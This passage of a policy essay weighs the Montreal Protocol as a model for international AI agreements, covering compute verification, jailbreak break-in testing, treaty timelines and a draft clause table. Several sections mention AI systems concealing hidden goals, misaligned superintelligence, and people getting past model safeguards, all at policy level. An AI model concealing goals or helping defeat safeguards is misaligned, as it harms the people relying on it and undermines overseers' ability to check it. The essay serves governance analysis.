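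The third premise is much weaker. It holds fairly well for safeguards that developers can already test, such as filters that stop a model from helping someone make a weapon. It fails for methods of showing that a very capable system has no hidden goals, because nobody yet knows how to tell whether such a method works.

Some people cite the Protocol without relying on the third premise. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a 2025 talk about MIRI's draft treaty, Aaron Scher lists the Protocol alongside agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to show that governments have done similar things before. He says this does not make an AI treaty easy.

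Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) come closer to the full argument in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They propose that a single international facility should develop all advanced AI, with a moratorium everywhere else. They cite the switches from CFCs to HFCs and from leaded to unleaded petrol as precedents. Unleaded petrol was less competitive at first, but it improved once governments restricted leaded petrol. They hope safer kinds of AI would improve in the same way.

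### Candidate molecules and candidate methods

In 1987, chemists knew the formulas of the likely CFC substitutes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, lists three conditions that allowed the Protocol to succeed: "identifiable alternative technologies", a clear scientific consensus, and financial arrangements that made cooperation attractive to developing countries.

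AI researchers also have candidate substitutes, but these are much less certain. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence for safer architectures. One of their examples is a system that imitates human reasoning so that people can predict its limits. They concede that none of their examples could compete with an ordinary model given more computing power.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes three other lines of research that governments might use to decide when to relax a limit on AI:

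- **Proof.** Researchers would extract the algorithm that a neural network has learned, then prove mathematically that it meets a safety requirement. Many developers consider this intractable.
- **Explanation.** Researchers would list every concept a model computes with and use the list to explain its outputs. Leading interpretability teams have recently moved away from such complete explanations.
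- **Attack.** Developers would pay people to try to get past a model's safeguards, and count how often they succeed.

One could reply that governments did not know which CFC substitutes would succeed either. Experts overestimated how much new chemicals would matter, so a government that waited for an agreed list of substitutes would have received the wrong list. This is a good reason not to require agreement on a single AI safety method before making any commitment.

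Chemists could recognise a CFC substitute when they had one. They could measure whether a gas cooled a refrigerator and test its toxicity on animals. Nobody has an equivalent test for hidden goals in an AI system more capable than any that exists. A method might work on today's models but fail on a more capable one that can defeat it.

Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist who studied the Antarctic ozone hole, gives another precedent in *The Crisis That United Humanity*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention about what the ozone treaty means for AI. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut several pollutants from new cars by 90%, without telling them how. Carmakers called this impossible, then developed the catalytic converter and met the target a little late. This precedent fits AI better than the ozone case in one way, because companies usually add safety methods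 to their products, as carmakers added catalytic converters, rather than replace the products. But it has the same limit as the ozone case, because regulators could measure exhaust emissions.

A closer AI equivalent of a CFC substitute might be a less powerful system that does the same job. Hausenloy and colleagues would not restrict narrow systems, including those that read medical images or detect fraud. Users of such systems could do without a more general model, much as electronics companies did without CFC-113.

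### What inspectors can count

A treaty needs something that countries can check. Alex Baxter suggests in *The Architecture of the Threshold* that computing power is today's equivalent of CFC production. Scher explains that it is a good candidate because one Nvidia H100 chip uses about as much electricity as a home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much power as a town. He also tentatively estimates that about three factories make the main component of all advanced AI chips. Large AI projects may therefore be easier to find than the illegal CFC-11 producers, whom scientists took more than five years to detect.

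Small clusters are harder to find, and inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Scher describes two possible checks, both at an early stage. The first limits how fast groups of chips can communicate, so that they can answer users' questions but cannot easily train a large model together. The second reruns a sample of the owner's work on other chips to see whether the results match.

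Even a perfect count of computing power would not show how dangerous AI models are. Finke points out that under a fixed computing limit, developers could still improve their models with better data and algorithms. By contrast, a tonne of CFC-12 did the same harm in 1998 as in 1987. Scher would restrict AI research as well as computing power, but he considers verifying the research restrictions one of the plan's weak points.

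Josephine Schwab, who works on climate and AI governance, wants governments to measure models by their capabilities instead. In *What AI governance can learn from climate*, a reader objects that her comparisons between climate and AI offer few practical lessons. She replies that governments could make some capability tests legally binding, so that a developer would need permission to deploy a model above a threshold. She thinks the Protocol worked because scientists gave policymakers specific indicators to act on, but admits that such thresholds are hard to set when AI changes so quickly. Her proposal is useful for deciding which models need scrutiny, but a capability test does not show whether a model is safe.

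Partial progress is also worth less in AI than it was for ozone. Every tonne of CFC that a company did not release spared some ozone. By contrast, a terrorist may need to get past a model's safeguards only once. Suppose attackers make 1,000 independent attempts, each with the same chance of success *p*. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds |
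| --- | --- |
| 1% | More than 99.99% |
| 0.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% |

Halving the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% barely reduces this kind of risk, while a hundredfold improvement reduces it a lot. A first step as modest as the Montreal cut would therefore do little good by itself, but it could be worthwhile if it led developers to expect much stricter limits and start the research needed to meet them.

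### Whether producers could profit

CFC producers could hope to sell the replacement, often at a higher price, whereas AI developers may see safety mainly as a cost. Hausenloy and colleagues use the term "safety tax" because a system that developers keep off the internet or give less computing power will be less useful to customers. Solomon thinks AI companies will be less willing to change than chemical companies were because of the money at stake. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, while AI models are the core business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

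The contrast is smaller than it looks, because CFC producers did not want to sell substitutes until they expected regulation. Susan Solomon says in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Susan Solomon* (2023) that companies looked for alternatives because American spray-can sales collapsed, but DuPont did not keep searching after the threat of further rules faded.

AI rules could have a similar effect. If customers could buy only models that had passed an independent test, the developer with the best safeguards would gain sales. Large customers could also set their own conditions, as McDonald's did for foam packaging. They would still need the test, because a bank, for example, can see whether a model answers questions well but not whether it has a hidden fault. This argument applies only to rules that let companies keep selling, so developers would have much more reason to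 fight a ban.

### The number of companies and countries

Solomon remembers perhaps a dozen CFC producers worldwide. Advanced AI is also concentrated. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble the computing power for a state-of-the-art model in 2023. But Grey and Segerie think AI involves more diverse actors. The number of organisations an agreement would need to cover also depends on the level of capability that worries governments. As chips and algorithms improve, more organisations can build models that only the leaders could build a few years earlier.

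A few violators could also do more harm under an AI agreement than under the Montreal Protocol. Illegal CFC-11 production only delayed the ozone layer's recovery, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, one secret project could kill everyone.

An AI agreement would not need every country at the start. Most of the 198 countries in the Montreal Protocol joined after the signing in Montreal, although the Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), the web page for Solomon's podcast episode, says that representatives of all 198 came there to sign it. Finke assumes that an AI agreement would begin with China and the members of NATO.

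Schwab's second lesson is that countries should face a penalty for leaving an agreement. She thinks the Paris Agreement on climate failed partly because countries could leave without one, whereas the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it. For AI, she suggests conditions on access to members' markets, or rules on legal liability.

Chips would be a good basis for trade restrictions because so few companies make them. But trade penalties work best on countries that depend on others, so they would put much less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, than the ozone rules put on a country that had to import its CFCs.

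### Market size and military value

Scher compares a CFC market of around $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in August 2025, a ratio of 400 to 1. But this sets a year's sales against the value investors place on all of a company's future profits. Allowing for some uncertainty, he suggests the AI industry is about one and a half orders of magnitude larger, or roughly 30 times. The Los Angeles Times put CFC sales at $2.7 billion in 1988, so the gap could easily be wider.

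A larger industry can lobby harder, and a ban would cost it more, but it can also afford more safety work. The price of HFC-134a mattered little to refrigerator makers, and an expensive test might matter as little to a company whose model earns billions.

The military objection is harder to answer. American forces and their suppliers used nearly half of the country's CFC-113 in 1986, but giving it up did not help the Soviet Union. Governments may believe, however, that more capable AI would help them win a war. Scher replies that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owners too, so nobody gains an advantage by building one. That should persuade any government that believes its engineers cannot control the system, but one that trusts its engineers will still see an advantage in building it. It is difficult to prove either side wrong because safety methods are immature.

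Arms treaties are a better guide than the ozone treaty, and their record is mixed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and their guns, including ships not yet designed. Finke notes that several members broke it in spirit or outright before Japan gave notice to end it. MIRI's full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), mentions the American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which dates from 1987, like the Montreal Protocol. The missile treaty had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations.

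### Time to correct mistakes

Ozone loss built up over years, so governments had time to tighten the Montreal limits when they proved too weak. Solomon suggests asking how hard it would be to undo a mistake with any given technology. CFC emissions were hard to undo because the chemicals last for decades, but governments acted before the damage became catastrophic.

Some AI harms might leave no such opportunity. Grey and Segerie point out that humanity could not learn from a catastrophe that ended it. Less extreme mistakes can also be permanent. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall every copy.

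Other AI harms do arrive gradually. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Governments could tighten rules on misuse as such figures rise, much as they tightened the CFC limits. But Finke warns that a quiet period under restrictions would be little evidence of whether the stronger systems they prevented would have been safe.

Schwab draws a different conclusion from uncertainty, arguing in *Governing the unprecedented* that our inability to forecast the next generation of AI may be the best reason for precaution. She is right that the possibility of sudden harm favours acting early, but this argument is separate from the one about substitutes. It would justify early limits even if no safety method ever followed, and it makes a modest first step followed by years of review look less adequate.

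Governments may also fail to act without a shock. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that foresight alone rarely produces durable international rules. Governments agreed on nuclear safety norms after Chernobyl, for example, and on new banking rules after the financial crisis of 2007–08. Jehn (2026) also credits the ozone hole with the urgency that helped start the Protocol. The hole was an unusually lucky warning, because it was dramatic but lay over a continent with almost no inhabitants. The AI incidents of 2026 were also fairly harmless warnings, but so far they have led only to calls for testing, not to binding limits.

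### Five-year lead times

DuPont needed about five years to bring its main substitute to market, and the treaty's schedule allowed for that. The same timetable would be far too slow for AI. If governments had signed an agreement modelled on the Montreal schedule when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the freeze would have begun around the start of 2025, and the first cut would not be due until around the start of 2029.

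Forecasts would also be a poor basis for a long schedule. Grey and Segerie describe a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters expected the best AI model to score 12.7% on a test of competition mathematics by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%.

Safety research can be faster than developing CFC substitutes, since it doesn't require factories or years of animal tests. Anthropic took less than eight months to meet its goal for finding jailbreaks. A company can also take just days to install a better filter on all the models it hosts, while CFCs remained in old refrigerators for decades. Still, quick success on one narrow problem does not show that researchers can solve the hardest ones before more capable systems appear.

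Finke proposes restricting AI first and deciding later what would justify relaxing the limits. Governments did the opposite with ozone. In the Vienna Convention of 1985 they promised to cooperate on research, and they did not agree to limit any chemicals until two years later. Finke thinks AI is developing too fast for that order. Under the proposal, members would accept a limit on training computation immediately, and a new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for raising it. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.

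If members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. That gives a country that dislikes the limit a reason to block agreement on the conditions and wait. The Montreal rules were safer in this respect because the limits stayed in force unless a large majority changed them. An AI agreement could copy that default.

Finke would also let a country withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a non-member catching up. The period is short because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months to build.

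### A dated requirement on the 1987 pattern

Suppose governments sign an agreement in mid-2027 that covers only the danger of someone getting past a model's safeguards and obtaining help with a biological or chemical weapon. The draft below follows the Montreal Protocol's structure but uses shorter deadlines. Its thresholds and dates are only illustrations.

| Clause | Draft requirement | Could governments write it today? |
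| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | The rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. | Yes, but they would have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. |
| Measure | Independent testers count break-ins per 1,000 hours of work. A break-in is a method that gets harmful answers to all ten questions on a secret list. | Mostly. Developers already run similar tests, but governments would need to agree on a standard one. |
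| Freeze | From January 2028, no developer may release a model with a higher rate than its 2027 model. | Yes, once testers have measured the 2027 rates. |
| First cut | From January 2029, the rate must be at most half the 2027 level. | Yes, though nobody knows what rate would be safe. |
| Review | Experts report every six months, and a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits for everyone. | Yes. |
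| Exemption | A named laboratory may use a model that fails the test for defensive research, for one year at a time. | Yes, but inspectors would struggle to check how it used the model. |
| Trade | Members sell no advanced chips to non-members and ban untested foreign models. | Yes for chips. Models on foreign websites would be hard to block. |
| Hidden goals | Developers show that a model is not concealing goals of its own. | No. Nobody has an accepted measure or pass mark. |

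Governments could write most of this now, but a single maximum rate for every developer would be better than copying the freeze and cut from 1987. Suppose one developer's 2027 model has eight break-ins per 1,000 hours and another's has two. If each had to halve its rate by 2029, the first would be allowed four and the second only one, so the careless developer would get the looser limit. A similar unfairness was tolerable in the ozone treaty because a tonne of CFCs did the same harm whoever released it, but attackers would choose the weaker AI model.

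The test also needs care. Finke describes one in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get a model to answer ten forbidden questions. None got harmful answers to all ten, but several people did within five days after the developers opened the challenge to the public.

Part of the difference is statistical. If break-ins happen independently at a steady rate, 3,000 hours of testing without one shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one per 1,000 hours. The public can put in many thousands of hours very quickly. A treaty should therefore require a public challenge as well as a private test, perhaps with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous questions.

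Developers would also train their models to pass the tests. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy any condition for relaxing a limit, whether or not doing so serves the condition's purpose. Testers would have to keep changing the questions, which would make results harder to compare from year to year. CFC inspectors did not have this problem, although companies could lie about how much CFC they produced.

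Governments could add a spending rule while better measures are being developed. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of international meetings of scientists, calls on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Auditors could check this today, though companies would be tempted to relabel ordinary research as safety work. The statement also says developers should have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross agreed red lines, but nobody can yet turn that requirement into a test for hidden goals.

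### What follows for each kind of commitment

The ozone case best supports requiring developers to reach a stated level of safety by a set date. Such a requirement makes sense where testers can count failures and developers have plausible ways to reduce them, as with safeguards against misuse. If governments set a similar deadline for detecting hidden goals in AI systems, companies would probably meet it with whatever weak test was available, and the public might wrongly conclude that the systems were safe.

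A duty to test and report is more like the Vienna Convention. Such a duty requires no mature safety method, and it could supply the baselines that a stricter agreement needs. The oversight and audits that Scholefield and colleagues propose above a computing threshold would help in the same way. But governments should not expect reporting alone to produce much new research. DuPont committed large sums to substitutes only after it faced binding limits.

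DuPont's 1975 pledge to stop making CFCs if evidence showed they were harmful is the most useful precedent for a halt triggered by a warning sign. The pledge did not specify what evidence would be enough or who would judge it. An AI agreement should therefore name the test result that triggers a halt and an outside body to decide whether it has occurred, and say what happens when the evidence is unclear.

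A ban until safety is shown hardly depends on the third premise, because governments do not need a safety method to stop large training runs. In one respect it would be easier than the CFC phase-out. If governments banned only models larger than today's, people could keep using the ones they have, whereas a refrigerator maker that lost its CFCs had to find something else. (MIRI's limits are stricter than that.)

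The hard part of an AI ban would be ending it. None of the treaties in Finke's survey, including the Montreal Protocol, contains a test for when its members no longer need it. The Protocol didn't need one because few people wanted CFCs back once the substitutes worked. Many people will keep wanting more capable AI, so members of a ban would eventually have to agree on what counts as proof of safety.
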